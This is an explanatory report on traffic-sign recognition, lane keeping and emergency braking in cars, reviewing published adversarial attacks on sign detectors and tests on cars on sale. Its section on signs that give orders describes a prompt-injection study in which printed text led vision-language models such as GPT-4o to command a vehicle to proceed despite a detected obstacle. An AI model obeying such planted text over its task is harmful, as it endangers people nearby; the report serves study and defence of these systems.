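# Trustworthy AI in automated driving: attacks on traffic-sign recognition and safety guarantees for lane keeping and emergency braking

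## How do cars read signs, hold a lane and brake, and what is a safety guarantee?

Many new cars have a camera behind the windscreen and a neural network, a program that has learned its task from examples, to interpret the images. Three functions rely on them. Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) detects and classifies signs, then passes the result to the driver or the car. Lane keeping steers to keep the car within its lane. Automatic emergency braking (AEB) applies the brakes without the driver when a collision appears imminent. TSR is close to standard equipment. *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of it for at least 13 of the 15 best-selling car brands in the United States.

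Neural networks make mistakes, some by accident and some because a person has altered a sign or a scene to cause them. Security researchers look for such alterations. Engineers and mathematicians try to establish, and sometimes to prove, what a car will not do despite such mistakes. Both groups need to understand how a car turns an image into movement.

### From image to movement

A car's software usually works in stages. *SoK* (Khan, Islam and Hasan, 2026), a review of 48 studies of attacks on car perception, divides it into three: perception, which turns sensor data into a description of the surroundings; planning, which chooses a path and a speed; and control, which issues the steering, throttle and brake commands. Each stage treats the previous stage's output as correct, so an early mistake can lead to a wrong command.

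A detector network takes a camera frame, for example of a street with a stop sign and a van, and outputs boxes, each with a class ("stop sign", "van") and a confidence score. Some detectors, such as YOLO, locate and label objects in one pass, which makes them fast. Others, such as Faster R-CNN, first propose regions and then label them, which is slower but usually more accurate. Software discards boxes that score below a threshold. A tracker then links the remaining boxes to those from earlier frames. It predicts where each known object should appear, compares the prediction with the new box and corrects its estimate. Because of these predictions, the tracker can keep following a sign that the detector misses for a few frames.

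Traffic-sign recognition (TSR) systems often only show the result to the driver, who decides what to do about it. *Here's How Cars Recognize Traffic Signs (And Why It Doesn't Always Work)* (Menon, 2026) describes the result appearing on the instrument cluster, the infotainment display or a head-up display. In a car that drives itself, the planner converts "stop sign, 30 metres ahead" into a speed profile that ends at the stop line, and the controller turns the profile into brake pressure. Some TSR systems also keep a detected sign in memory until the car has passed its position (spatial memorisation), which considerably changes an attacker's chance of success.

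Lane keeping uses the same frame differently. A network marks the lane lines, and software smooths them over successive frames and computes two numbers: the cross-track error *e*, the sideways distance from the car's centre to the lane's centre, and the heading error *ψ*, the angle between the car and the lane. A controller turns these into a steering angle. One common rule, the Stanley controller, sets the angle to

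*ψ* + arctan(*k·e* / *v*),

where *v* is the speed and *k* a tuning constant. The car steers to cancel the angle and adds a correction that grows with the offset and shrinks with speed. With *k* at 1 per second, a car 0.3 metres off centre at 72 km/h gets a correction of about 0.9 degrees. The formula also shows how perception errors get through. If the network places both lane lines 0.3 metres too far left, the controller will hold the car 0.3 metres too far left, with a computed error of zero.

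The useful quantity for braking is the time to collision, which is the gap to the obstacle divided by the closing speed. If a van is 20 metres ahead and the gap is closing at 10 metres per second, the time to collision is two seconds. The system usually warns the driver first, then brakes if the driver does not react in time, according to Transport Canada's *How this technology works*. *Analysis of AEB False Positives in Urban Bus Operations* (Gong and Wang, 2026) studies Volvo city buses whose system tracks objects by radar and camera and can command anything from partial to full braking.

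Radar is used mostly for emergency braking. It measures distance and speed directly and works in fog and rain, but it resolves shapes poorly. Lidar times laser pulses to produce precise three-dimensional points, but it costs more than a camera. Neither sensor is much help in reading the number painted on a speed-limit sign, so sign recognition depends on the camera, sometimes with a map as a check. Detailed maps also help a car work out its position, to within centimetres in some systems, which gives lane keeping a reference other than the painted lines.

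Cars that combine sensors do so either early, by merging the raw data before detecting objects, or late, by detecting objects separately in each sensor's data and matching the detections that overlap enough. Requiring sensors to agree should filter out mistakes, but Khan and colleagues caution that attackers can then target the matching rule itself.

### Who is driving, and where

A misread sign is more dangerous when no alert driver is there to correct the car. SAE's *J3016_202104 Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), the engineering society's standard vocabulary, sorts features into levels from 0 to 5. The level describes the feature in use at a given moment, not the car. A level 1 feature steers or controls speed, and a level 2 feature does both. Both levels are driver assistance, and the driver must watch the road throughout. From level 3 upwards,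 the system drives. A level 3 system may ask the person to take over. A level 4 system needs no such help but works only within set limits, and a level 5 system has no such limits.

AEB and lane-keeping assistance do not fit this scheme well. SAE's text excludes both because they intervene only briefly and leave the driver's role unchanged, but a chart from SAE (2022) lists emergency braking as an example of level 0, where the driver is also still driving.

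These limits are called the operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and light in which a function is meant to work. For example, one feature may cover motorway traffic jams, and another a single neighbourhood in good weather. Newly Possible's *Driving Automation Definitions* treats the level and the domain together as a promise from the developer to the public. This interpretation is useful because it makes clear that a failure outside the domain does not break the promise, even if it causes a serious crash.

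### Separate modules or one network

The chain described so far is a modular design. An end-to-end system instead learns the whole mapping from sensor data to a steering command or a planned path. ALVINN, an early neural network, mapped road images to steering commands, and PilotNet later learned from human demonstrations to steer a car on real roads. Guan, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Planning-Oriented End-to-End Autonomous Driving* that current end-to-end systems rarely resemble these two. Many keep internal maps, object lists or safety filters, but count as end-to-end because their developers train all the parts to improve the final driving plan.

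Each design has its own weakness. Engineers can locate failures in a modular system, but a detector that scores well on detection may still discard information the planner needs. A network that imitates human drivers has trouble once it strays from what those drivers did, because it reaches situations that were rare in its training, makes more errors, and strays further. These errors compound only in a closed loop, where the car's actions change what it perceives next, so replaying recorded video cannot reveal the problem.

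In 2022, *SoK* by Shen, Wang and colleagues reported that industry relied mostly on modular designs and used end-to-end networks only for demonstrations. This has since changed. In September 2026, Mercedes-Benz signed a production deal to put a learned driving system from the British company Wayve into cars within two years (Lambert, 2026, *Mercedes-Benz signs deal to put Wayve AI Driver in cars*). Other designs combine the two approaches. According to *E2E自動運転サミット2026 イベントリポート* (日経ビジネス電子版 Special, 2026), a sponsored report on a Japanese industry summit, the chip maker NVIDIA runs a classical system beside a learned one, and an arbiter chooses between their planned paths in real time.

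### Deliberate errors and what the attacker knows

An adversarial perturbation is a change to an input chosen to make a model err. A digital perturbation alters pixel values and requires access to the images inside the car. A physical perturbation alters the scene, for instance with stickers, posters or projected light, and must keep working as distance, angle and daylight change. *AD$^2$* (2026), a study of attacks on end-to-end driving, adds interference with the sensor hardware by sound or electromagnetic waves. Researchers studying attacks on sign recognition mostly focus on hiding attacks, which stop the system from detecting a real sign, and appearing attacks, which make it detect a sign that is not there.

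How alarming a result is depends on how much the attacker had to know. NIST (2025), the US standards agency, defines a white-box attack as one made with full knowledge of the system, including its training data and architecture, and a black-box attack as one made with little or none. Grey-box attacks fall between the two. *Dynamic Deception* (2026) separates knowledge of the model from knowledge of the whole system, since an attacker may know every detail of a detector without knowing which tracker the car uses to process its output.

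*Safety in Embodied AI* (2026) describes two main routes for black-box attackers. They can query the target model and learn from its outputs, or they can develop an attack on a substitute model and hope it also works on the target. Wang and colleagues consider the second route, called a transfer attack, the most realistic threat to cars on sale, because manufacturers do not publish their models and no general method exists for reconstructing them. NIST describes white-box attacks as a way to test a system against the worst case. Their results are poor estimates of what someone without access to the model could do to a passing car.

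### Three levels of failure

Failures can occur at three levels: the model, the system and the car. The model can misread a frame. The system can report something wrong, such as when the tracker never registers the sign or the dashboard shows the wrong speed limit. The car can behave dangerously, by running the stop line or braking for no reason. A failure at one level need not lead to a failure at the next, and much of the confusion in this field comes from assuming that errors on frames show how the car will behave.

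In *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2023) tested whether attacks that hide stop signs from a detector also make a car run them. They printed full-size stop signs altered by published attacks, filmed them along a real road from 45 metres down to 4, and computed how often four detectors found the sign in each stretch of road. They then fed those detection rates into a simulated car with a tracker, a planner and controllers, and drove it towards a stop sign ten times each at 25, 30 and 35 mph. The best attack succeeded on 71% of single frames, but none of the attacks caused the simulated car to commit a stop-sign violation.

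Where the attacks worked explains this result. At 30 mph the car needed about 15 metres to brake. Between 20 and 15 metres from the sign, one of the attacked detectors still found it on 90.4% of frames. At 20 frames per second, the car spends about seven frames in that stretch. If misses were independent, the chance of missing the sign on all seven would be below one in ten million. The simulation treated misses as random, but a real sticker under real light may cause several misses in a row, so the true chance is probably higher.

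The rest of the chain does not protect the car against every attack. When the same researchers redesigned the attacks to account for braking distance and the apparent size of the sign, the violation rate rose by around 70%. The early attacks therefore had the wrong target, and their results are weak evidence that cars are safe.

### Missed detections and false activations

A missed detection occurs when the system fails to detect something that is there. A false activation occurs when it brakes or steers although no hazard is present. For a given set of sensors and software, reducing one type of error tends to increase the other, because both depend on how much evidence the system requires before it acts.

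An emergency braking system must decide how late to brake. A car closing at speed *v* on a stationary obstacle, with deceleration *a*, needs a distance of *v*²/2*a* to stop. Dividing by *v* gives the latest time to collision at which braking can still prevent a crash, *v*/2*a*. At 54 km/h and 8 m/s², that is a little under one second. A system that waits that long has no margin for a late detection or a wet road. Braking at two and a half seconds leaves plenty of margin, but many drivers are about to brake or steer round the obstacle themselves at that point. Early systems tended to brake late. IEEE Spectrum's *Autonomous Emergency Braking* recounts a ride at the 2013 Frankfurt Motor Show whose most striking feature was how late the car braked.

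The choice is harder because hazards are rare. At 20 frames per second, a system makes 72,000 decisions an hour, nearly all of them with no hazard in view. A false alarm on one frame in a million would still cause an unnecessary emergency stop about every 14 hours of driving. Designers can require confirmation over several frames or from a second sensor, but this slows the system's reaction.

Gong and Wang examined recordings from 20 London buses whose AEB ran in shadow mode, logging its decisions without braking. They classed 63 of the 123 activations as false. An activation counted as false if the time to collision was still above a limit that depended on speed (at least 1.4 seconds), or if the driver did not brake within 1.2 seconds. The driver criterion is debatable, since AEB exists for drivers who fail to brake, and 21 of the 63 were classed as false on that criterion alone. Even without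 those, 42 of the 123 activations came too early by the time-to-collision limit. False activations matter more on a bus than in a car, because hard braking can injure standing passengers.

### What a guarantee consists of

Every safety guarantee has a property, a set of conditions and a method. The property is what will or will not happen, such as "the car does not touch the obstacle". The conditions say when the property holds. The method is the ground for believing it, and methods differ greatly in strength:

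- A proof covers every case that meets the conditions. For neural networks it may use bound propagation, which computes limits that the output cannot leave.
- A statistical bound limits how often failures occur. If 3,000 independent trials all succeed, the failure rate is below about one in a thousand, with 95% confidence, provided that future driving resembles the trials.
- A test establishes what happened in the cases tested. Anything beyond them is extrapolation.

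The US braking rule, published in the Federal Register as *Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards; Automatic Emergency Braking Systems for Light Vehicles* (2024), has the same three parts. The car must avoid a collision (property) in set track scenarios at up to 100 km/h (conditions), and testing must show that it does (method).

A safety guarantee holds only under certain conditions, which get the least attention and do the most harm when they fail. Suppose an engineer proves that a car at 50 km/h always stops before an obstacle that it detects at 20 metres or more. The proof assumes a delay of half a second and a deceleration of 8 m/s². The car covers 6.9 metres during the delay and 12.1 while braking, 19 in total, so the proof is correct. On packed snow, where the car can decelerate at only 2 m/s², it needs 55 metres to stop and hits the obstacle at about 43 km/h. If the road is dry but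 the camera detects a pedestrian in dark clothing only at 12 metres, the car hits the pedestrian at about 38 km/h. The proof is still correct in both cases, but its conditions are not met, so it does not guarantee that the car will stop in time. An engineer can measure the grip of a road surface and allow for it, but the detection distance depends on a neural network and cannot be calculated from a physics formula.

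## How can a traffic sign be changed so that a car misreads it?

The mathematics that engineers use to train a neural network also lets an attacker search for changes that mislead it. The search is easiest on a digital image and much harder on a sign beside a road.

### Following the gradient

During training, software measures a network's error on an image with a loss function *J*(*x*, *y*). The loss is high when the network gives a low probability to the correct class *y* of the image *x*. Training adjusts the network's weights to lower the loss. An attacker leaves the weights alone and adjusts the image to raise the loss, within a limit:

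maximise *J*(*x* + *δ*, *y*) subject to |*δᵢ*| ≤ *ε* for every pixel value *i*.

*δ* is the perturbation and *ε* is the most that any pixel value may change. Without this limit the problem would be trivial, because the attacker could paste an unrelated picture over the stop sign.

The simplest method takes a single step. For small changes, the loss rises by about Σ *gᵢδᵢ*, where *gᵢ*, the gradient, is the rate at which the loss changes with pixel value *i*. Each term is largest when *δᵢ* has the same sign as *gᵢ* and the full size *ε*. This gives the fast gradient sign method:

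*x′* = *x* + *ε* · sign(∇*J*(*x*, *y*)).

The change to each pixel may be too small to notice, but thousands of such changes add up. A colour image of 32 by 32 pixels holds 3,072 values. If their gradients all have about the same size *g*, the attack raises the loss by 3,072*εg*. Random noise of the same strength raises the loss at some pixels and lowers it at others, so it typically changes the total by only √3,072 *εg*, or about 55*εg*. The attack's effect on the loss is about 55 times as large, so a network that copes well with grainy photographs can still fail.

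This calculation treats the loss as a straight line, which is accurate only close to the original image. The iterated method takes many small steps of size *α* instead. It recomputes the gradient after each step and brings any pixel value that has strayed too far back within the limit:

*x*ₖ₊₁ = clip(*x*ₖ + *α* · sign(∇*J*(*x*ₖ, *y*))).

To force a particular wrong answer, the attacker lowers the loss for that class instead of raising the loss for the correct one.

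Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, applied both methods to 100 street photographs with stop signs, allowing changes of up to a fifth of the brightness range. YOLO detected the sign in 30% of the original photographs, many of which showed it far away. It detected the sign in 8% of them after the one-step attack and in none after the iterated attack.

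Classifiers, which label an image already cropped to the sign, are vulnerable too. Ji, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *The Outline of Deception*, trained a classifier to 99.4% accuracy on Chinese signs. Their own attack fooled it 89% of the time, and projected gradient descent, a common version of the iterated attack, fooled it about as often. Much of the research uses the German Traffic Sign Recognition Benchmark (GTSRB), a public collection of sign photographs. Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Physical-World Attacks on Deep Learning Visual Classification*, found that a classifier trained on GTSRB with 95.7% accuracy misread a real stop sign in most photographs once the sign carried stickers designed with gradients.

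### Why a printed pattern often fails

Stickers like these took more work than a digital attack. Eykholt and colleagues list the obstacles: distance, angle and light vary, the attacker can alter the sign but not its background, printers cannot reproduce every colour, and cameras cannot register very faint changes. *Adversarial Examples in Environment Perception for Automated Driving* (Yan and Yin, 2025) describes adversarial perturbations as imperceptible to human eyes. That is true of many digital attacks, but a physical perturbation must be strong enough for a camera to detect from across a junction, so people can usually see it too, and the attacker can only hope they mistake it for graffiti or advertising.

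Lu and colleagues tested how well a digital attack works once the altered image is printed. They printed altered and unaltered stop signs on A4 paper and photographed them from 0.5 and 1.5 metres, which corresponds to a few metres for a full-size sign. At the shorter distance, YOLO found 65% of the unaltered signs but only 29% of those altered by the iterated attack. At the longer distance, it found 28% of the unaltered signs and 27% of the altered ones, so the attack had almost no effect, although the detector was already missing most of the unaltered signs.

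The group also fixed printed signs to a real stop sign and drove towards it with the YOLO detector running. YOLO rarely misread the altered versions, though it once labelled one a sports ball for two frames. The researchers argued that a moving car would see the correct sign in most frames, so a majority vote over recent frames would protect it.

Their tests support a narrower conclusion. They optimised each pattern for a single photograph, and the fine detail that fooled the detector at one size disappeared at another. They left open whether someone could design a pattern that works from most viewpoints, and the answer came within months.

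### Robust Physical Perturbations

Eykholt and colleagues made the varied viewing conditions part of the optimisation. Their method, Robust Physical Perturbations, looks for a single perturbation *δ* that minimises

*λ*‖*M·δ*‖ + *N*(*δ*) + E[ *J*( *f*(*x* + *T*(*M·δ*)), *y\** ) ].

The last term makes the pattern robust. In it, *f* is the classifier, *y\** is the wrong class that the attacker wants, and E is an average over many images *x* of the same sign. Some are photographs taken from different distances and angles and in different light, and others are copies cropped, brightened or distorted by software to add variation. The function *T* turns and scales the perturbation to match each image. A pattern that works from only one spot scores badly on this average.

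The remaining terms keep the pattern practical. The mask *M* confines it to chosen parts of the sign, for example shapes that resemble graffiti. The first term, weighted by *λ*, penalises large changes, and *N* grows when the pattern contains colours that a printer cannot reproduce.

The group tested the GTSRB classifier, for which they had replaced the German stop signs with American ones, and a second classifier that distinguished 17 common US signs with 91% accuracy. In the laboratory, they photographed each altered stop sign from 15 positions, at distances of 1.5 to 12 metres and angles of up to 60 degrees. A poster covering the whole face of the sign made the US classifier read "speed limit 45" from every position. Black and white stickers on a real sign had the same effect from every position when they looked like abstract art, and from two-thirds of the positions when they looked like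 graffiti. The GTSRB classifier read a stop sign with art stickers as "speed limit 80" from 80% of the positions.

For the road tests, the researchers filmed with a phone from a car approaching at up to 20 mph and classified every tenth frame. The poster fooled the US classifier in all of these frames, and the art stickers fooled it in 84.8%. The stickers fooled the GTSRB classifier in 87.5% of frames.

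Some of the laboratory attacks succeeded only by a small margin. From one position, the US classifier gave the speed limit a confidence of 39% and the stop sign 30%. A system that ignored every result below 50% would have rejected the false speed limit from four of the 15 positions, but it would still have missed the stop sign from those four.

A larger weakness is that the researchers knew everything about the classifiers and cropped every image by hand. When they varied the crop at random, the US classifier read about 70% of the images as the intended speed limit, and the GTSRB classifier about 60%. Both still misread at least 90% of the images in some way. A car's software must also find the sign in the whole street scene first, a step these experiments left out.

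### The reply from attacks on detectors

Faster R-CNN is harder to fool than a classifier, because the regions it proposes overlap and the stop sign can survive in any of them. Chen, Cornelius and colleagues (2018), in *ShapeShifter*, therefore averaged the attacker's loss over all *m* proposed regions *r* as well as over the viewing conditions:

E[ (1/*m*) Σᵣ *L*(*F*(*x′*ᵣ), *y\**) ] + *c* · ‖*x′* − *x*‖².

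Here *F*(*x′*ᵣ) is the detector's classification of region *r*, *L* measures how far it is from the wrong class *y\**, and *c* sets the penalty for visible changes. The detector discards most of its overlapping regions, and gradients do not pass through that step. The researchers therefore ran the detector first, treated the surviving regions as fixed, and optimised the classifications within them. They changed only the red part of the sign so that people could still read the white lettering.

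They then printed three boldly altered stop signs, designed so that the detector would classify one as a person, one as a sports ball, and one as anything except a stop sign. In a car park, they drove towards each at 5 to 15 mph, with an ordinary stop sign beside it for comparison. Faster R-CNN found the ordinary sign in every frame. It recognised the "person" sign as a stop sign in one of 405 frames, and never recognised the other two, in 445 and 367 frames. In most frames it did not detect the altered sign as any object at all. A majority vote across frames, the safeguard that Lu and colleagues had proposed, would have discarded the only correct detection.

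The patterns had to be conspicuous to work reliably. Indoors, from 15 positions, the bold signs escaped recognition 73% to 93% of the time, and subtler versions only 13% to 53%. Success also depended heavily on the detector. Chen and colleagues tested the indoor photographs on seven other detectors. Six recognised the "anything except a stop sign" version in all 15 photographs, and the seventh in 12. The "person" version transferred better to some detectors, two of which recognised it in only one or two photographs.

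Three of the four researchers behind the 2017 objection changed their position that December. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, 2017) presented images and physical objects that fooled both Faster R-CNN and YOLO, although they needed large perturbations.

An attacker who knows the detector can therefore fool it on most frames as a car slowly approaches a stop sign. The car may still stop, as Wang, Luo and colleagues showed in simulated drives.

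### Hiding a sign or inventing one

The *ShapeShifter* signs worked mainly as hiding attacks. Stickers that make a car read a stop sign as a speed limit sign both hide the stop sign and make a speed limit sign appear.

Appearing attacks have an advantage over hiding attacks in a moving car. Suppose an attack succeeds on half of all frames, independently, and the camera records 20 frames as the car passes. If the system registers a sign after one detection, an appearing attack needs to succeed on only one frame, so it fails about once in a million passes. A hiding attack must succeed on all 20 frames, which happens about once in a million passes. Even with a 90% success rate per frame, it would work only 12% of the time. The gap is smaller if the system requires several detections or if errors persist from one frame to the next. Spatial memorisation also favours appearing attacks, because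 it preserves a false sign as readily as a real one.

Hiding a sign from a car's detector with stickers requires access to that sign, but a false sign can go on a billboard, the back of a van or a T-shirt. A car that misses a hidden stop sign may drive through a junction without slowing, while one that detects a false stop sign may brake on an open road with traffic close behind.

### Shadows, projectors and invisible light

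Stickers are cheap, but they stay on the sign, where people can notice and remove them. An attacker can instead use light, which leaves no trace once it is switched off. Ji and colleagues review attacks with projectors, lasers, neon light and reflected light. They say these attacks have long range and are well concealed, but require expensive equipment and suitable surrounding light. In their own digital comparison, simulated shadows fooled a classifier about as often as stickers along the sign's edge, but changed the average pixel three times as much.

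Some attacks use light that people cannot see. *Invisible Reflections* aims an infrared laser at the sign. A camera without an infrared filter records the reflection as a coloured patch, while a person sees an ordinary sign. The attack therefore depends on the camera as well as the network, and it works poorly against a camera that blocks infrared light.

GhostStripe uses visible light that flickers too fast for the human eye to notice. Many cameras have a rolling shutter, which captures an image row by row. If the light changes between rows, the image shows coloured stripes across the sign. The stripes must fall in much the same place in every frame to produce a steady misreading, so the attacker has to match the light to the camera's timing and the car's movement, which isn't necessary with a sticker.

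### Signs drawn by image generators

In the past, appearing attacks often looked like coloured noise and worked poorly on models other than the one used to design them. Ma, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving*, tried to solve both problems with a text-to-image model, which draws a picture from a written description. Their method, DiffSign, describes a traffic sign to this model but replaces the features people use to recognise it, for example by putting a cartoon figure where the lettering would be.

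The software places each picture in a street scene, runs a detector on it and adjusts the generator's inputs to lower the sum *Lₛ* + *λL*ₔ. The detection loss *L*ₔ falls as the detector becomes more confident that it sees the target sign. The similarity loss *Lₛ* falls as the picture better matches the description of the replacement features, as measured by CLIP, a model that compares images with text. Removing the detection loss cut the success rate in digital tests to below 1%. The rate stayed high without the similarity loss, at 89% for stop signs, but the word "STOP" often reappeared in the pictures, so people would recognise them too.

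DiffSign exploits a difference between how people and detectors recognise signs. When the researchers removed the lettering from generated stop signs, people still identified a stop sign in only 19% of judgements, but the detector did so 82% of the time. Removing the octagonal shape lowered the detector's rate to 62%. Without lettering, shape, colour or pattern, it still reported a stop sign in 54% of cases.

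For the outdoor tests, the group printed posters 60 centimetres across and filmed them from several angles, from up to 30 metres away. The camera had the same settings as Baidu Apollo, an automated driving system. The detector reported the false stop sign in 85% of frames in sunshine, 75% under cloud and 48% at night. It reported a false 5 km/h limit in at least 96% of frames in all three conditions. The overall success rate was 83%.

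The clearest improvement was in fooling detectors that the attack was not designed on. The researchers designed the posters using one version of YOLO, then tested the false stop sign on six other detectors, viewed head-on in sunshine. It succeeded in 64% to 100% of frames. In a digital comparison across eight detectors, DiffSign averaged 83%, while an older pixel-based attack averaged 17%, despite reaching 99% on the model used to design it. Shared training data may explain part of DiffSign's success, since detectors trained on the same public photographs may learn similar shortcuts. A carmaker's private data could differ more, although two cars on sale also detected the false signs.

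Ma and colleagues also ran ten simulated drives. The car stopped for the false stop sign every time, but never for any of three older versions. The results differed because of range. In outdoor footage, the detector recognised the DiffSign poster from up to 30 metres away, but the pixel-based poster from only about 15 metres.

The posters are more noticeable than the technical results might suggest. In a survey of 121 people, 21% thought that the image contained a real stop sign, and only 41% thought it likely to appear in daily life. The second figure is about three times that for pixel-based attacks.

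### Patches along the edge

Most patches cover the part of a sign that drivers look at, such as the number. Ji and colleagues altered only a thin band along the edge, which on average takes up less than a tenth of the image. One network finds the sign's outline, and another generates the band's colours and texture. The loss function favours bands that cause misclassification and resemble their surroundings. Texture counts towards the loss only once the colours roughly match, because Ji and colleagues reasoned that people overlook differences in texture while the colours clash.

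The digital tests tried the attack on four classifiers, using 265 images from 53 classes of Chinese signs. The attack's best success rates during 100 rounds of training ranged from 80% to 92%, depending on the classifier. A wider band worked better but covered more of the sign.

Printed versions fooled the classifiers less often. The researchers photographed them in daylight with a phone, from 0.5 to 1.5 metres away and up to 15 degrees to either side, then cropped the photographs. The classifier used to design the patches misread 78% of the photographs, and the other three misread 43% to 52%. All four had read the unaltered printouts correctly.

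The distances tested make these results hard to apply to a road. An A4 sheet is about a third as wide as a sign 60 centimetres across, so 1.5 metres from the sheet corresponds to between four and five metres from the real sign. That is well inside the braking distance at 30 mph, so a car at that speed could not stop in time for a stop sign. The patches also succeeded less often as the distance grew, so they would probably be less effective at the distances from which a car needs to read the sign.

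### Signs that give orders

Some newer driving systems use a vision-language model, which takes images and text as input and produces text. One of them, DriveLM, gives the model pictures from six cameras and a series of questions about the scene, and ends with a command such as "brake". Such a model can read any writing in view and may treat it as an instruction. Security researchers call this a prompt injection.

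Burbano, Ortiz and colleagues (2025), in *CHAI*, looked for signs that exploit this. Their work, which they presented at the SaTML conference in 2026, counts how many of *n* images lead the model to the attacker's chosen command:

maximise Σᵢ **1**[ *f*(*p*, *g*(*Iᵢ*, *π*)) = *yᵢ* ].

The model *f* receives the system's questions *p* and an image *Iᵢ*, to which *g* has added a sign with wording and colours *π*. The term equals one if the model answers with the target command *yᵢ*, and zero otherwise. As with Robust Physical Perturbations, one design must work on many images. The attacker needs no gradients, but must know the system's questions and be able to query the model. A second language model proposes short phrases and learns from the ones that fail. A statistical search then selects the best combination of phrase and colours.

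The attack's success depends on both the sign's wording and its appearance. In a drone-landing task, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, followed 6% of signs with optimised colours but a phrase taken from an older method. It followed 26% of signs with the new phrases in plain colours, and 73% when the researchers optimised both. Lettering had little effect on the detectors in the DiffSign study, but this attack depends on it. A conventional adversarial patch that covered 5.5% of the image succeeded only 10% of the time on another vision-language model.

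The success rates below come from very different settings. For each model, the first figure is how often it gave the attacker's command without the sign, and the second is how often it did so with the sign. InternVL is a smaller model with openly available weights. The first three rows use images that were not used in the design.

| Task | What the model saw | GPT-4o | InternVL |
|---|---|---|---|
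| Driving (DriveLM) | Recorded street photographs, signs added digitally | 2.1% → 81.9% | 33.1% → 51.3% |
| Drone landing | Simulated images | 0% → 71.4% | 21.9% → 52.2% |
| Drone looking for a police car | Simulated images | 0% → 91.0% | 15.0% → 66.5% |
| Small robot car, sign on the obstacle | Camera photographs of printed signs | 4.3% → 87.8% | 17.4% → 54.3% |
| Small robot car, sign beside the route | Camera photographs of printed signs | 4.3% → 92.5% | 17.4% → 42.1% |

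In the DriveLM test, the model assessed individual photographs from nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from city streets, and did not control a moving car. The closed-loop test used a simulated drone. After the researchers put up a sign on the more dangerous of two roofs, the drone landed there in 92% of runs.

Only the robot-car test combined printed signs with a real camera. A second robot blocked the car's way, so the correct command was to stop, and the attack counted as a success if the model's command was to proceed. UC Santa Cruz's *Misleading text in the physical world can hijack AI-enabled robots* describes the robot driving itself through the corridors of a university building, but the published success rates are based on the models' commands for photographs from its camera, not on collisions.

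InternVL gave the attacker's command for a third of the street photographs even without a sign, so the signs added only 18 percentage points. GPT-4o made far fewer mistakes without them but followed the signs much more often, which Burbano and colleagues attribute to its better reading ability. It also followed signs in Chinese, Spanish and a mixture of Spanish and English, which some bystanders might not understand. In one example, it followed the attacker's sign and recommended a left turn despite a genuine stop sign in view.

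GPT-4o's explanations suggest that it had often detected the danger. In one robot test, it generated a warning that the car might hit something if it moved forward, then treated the printed words as evidence that it was safe to proceed. Better obstacle detection would not correct that mistake. A car also cannot ignore all writing, because it has to obey real signs and the boards that road workers hold up.

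Both models were general-purpose products not trained specifically for driving, and Burbano and colleagues left open how a model trained for the task would respond. Their attacker also had the advantage of knowing the system's exact questions.

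## How often do cars on sale misread signs, altered or not?

Because carmakers keep their detectors secret, the only way to learn whether an attack works on a particular car is to drive the car past the altered sign. Wang and colleagues did this on a larger scale than anyone before, and nearly all the attacks failed. Unaltered signs cause more trouble. In a British test in 2026, three current models got between one in ten and one in four speed limit changes wrong.

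### Thirty attacks on four cars

Wang and colleagues borrowed or rented four car models from 2023 and 2024. They agreed with the manufacturers not to name the four, but they published a list of five models that includes one decoy: the Tesla Model 3, Toyota Camry, Nissan Sentra, Mazda CX-30 and Hyundai Tucson. One car recognised only stop signs, two recognised only speed limits, and one recognised both, which gave the researchers five functions to attack.

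Wang's group chose hiding attacks because these disable sign recognition outright, and tested the three that had already transferred between detectors in physical tests. These were a version of Robust Physical Perturbations adapted to detectors, an attack by Zhao and colleagues (2019), and one from *Fooling the Eyes of Autonomous Vehicles* by Jia, Lu and colleagues (2022). None of the original teams had released their code, so Wang's group rebuilt the attacks with the original teams' advice. The rebuilt attacks did about as well as the originals or better on the detectors used in the original papers.

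The researchers used two detectors, YOLO v5 and Faster R-CNN, to compute each attack, and printed the results as stickers for a stop sign and a 25 mph sign. Three attacks, two detectors and five functions gave 30 combinations.

They tested on the roof of a car park on sunny afternoons, driving at 5 mph, the limit there. Each approach began about 50 metres away, too far for the car to detect even an unaltered sign. An attack on a speed limit sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the limit when the car passed the sign, and an attack on a stop sign succeeded if the dashboard did not show the sign before the car passed it. They drove each combination three times.

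The cars displayed the unaltered signs on every run. Of the 30 attacks, 28 failed on all three runs and two succeeded on all three, a success rate of 6.67%. The original papers had reported an average of 51.6% for transfers between research detectors. Both successes were against stop-sign recognition in the car that also recognised speed limits, and that car read the altered speed-limit signs correctly.

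Success on research detectors poorly predicted success on cars. Robust Physical Perturbations had the lowest reported transfer rate of the three attacks, 18.9%, but one version fooled a car every time. The attack from Jia and colleagues had the highest rate, 89.8%, but never fooled a car. The two successful attacks also depended on the detector used to compute them. Robust Physical Perturbations worked with Faster R-CNN and Zhao's attack worked with YOLO v5, but both failed when the detectors were swapped.

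With only three runs per combination, an attack that works on one approach in three has about a 30% chance of failing all three, so some of the 28 may be less harmless than they look. Wang and colleagues doubt that more runs would change much, because a car has several chances to detect the sign on each approach and they saw no variation. Thirty runs per combination would also have taken at least ten hours for each car, and the daylight would have changed in that time. Earlier car tests by Jia's group and others tried each attack only once.

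The group estimates that its results apply to at least 33.2% of the cars with TSR sold in the United States in 2023. This estimate is generous because the group counted all sales by the five listed brands, including the decoy's, and treated one model as representative of each brand.

### Cars that remember signs

During the tests, the researchers noticed that the dashboards did not simply show what the camera was detecting. Speed limits appeared only when the car was halfway past the sign, which is sensible because the new limit starts there. The car they had fooled normally kept a stop sign on display until it had passed the sign.

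To test how long the cars could store a sign, the group parked each one and showed it a sign at the roadside for one or three seconds. They then hid the sign, waited 20, 40 or 60 seconds, and drove past the empty spot. Three of the four cars behaved on every run as if the sign were still there. As the car passed the spot, a speed limit appeared on the dashboard or a stop sign disappeared from the dashboard. The fourth car, which recognised only stop signs, never did this.

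The trackers described earlier typically keep a lost object for at most three seconds, but these cars kept the sign for a minute and dropped it only after passing its position. This spatial memorisation makes the average success rate per frame a misleading measure of an attack. Wang and colleagues give the example of an attack that always fails in one half of the approach and always succeeds in the other, for an average of 50%. Because the car remembers any sign it detects, this attack never works as a hiding attack but always works as an appearing attack.

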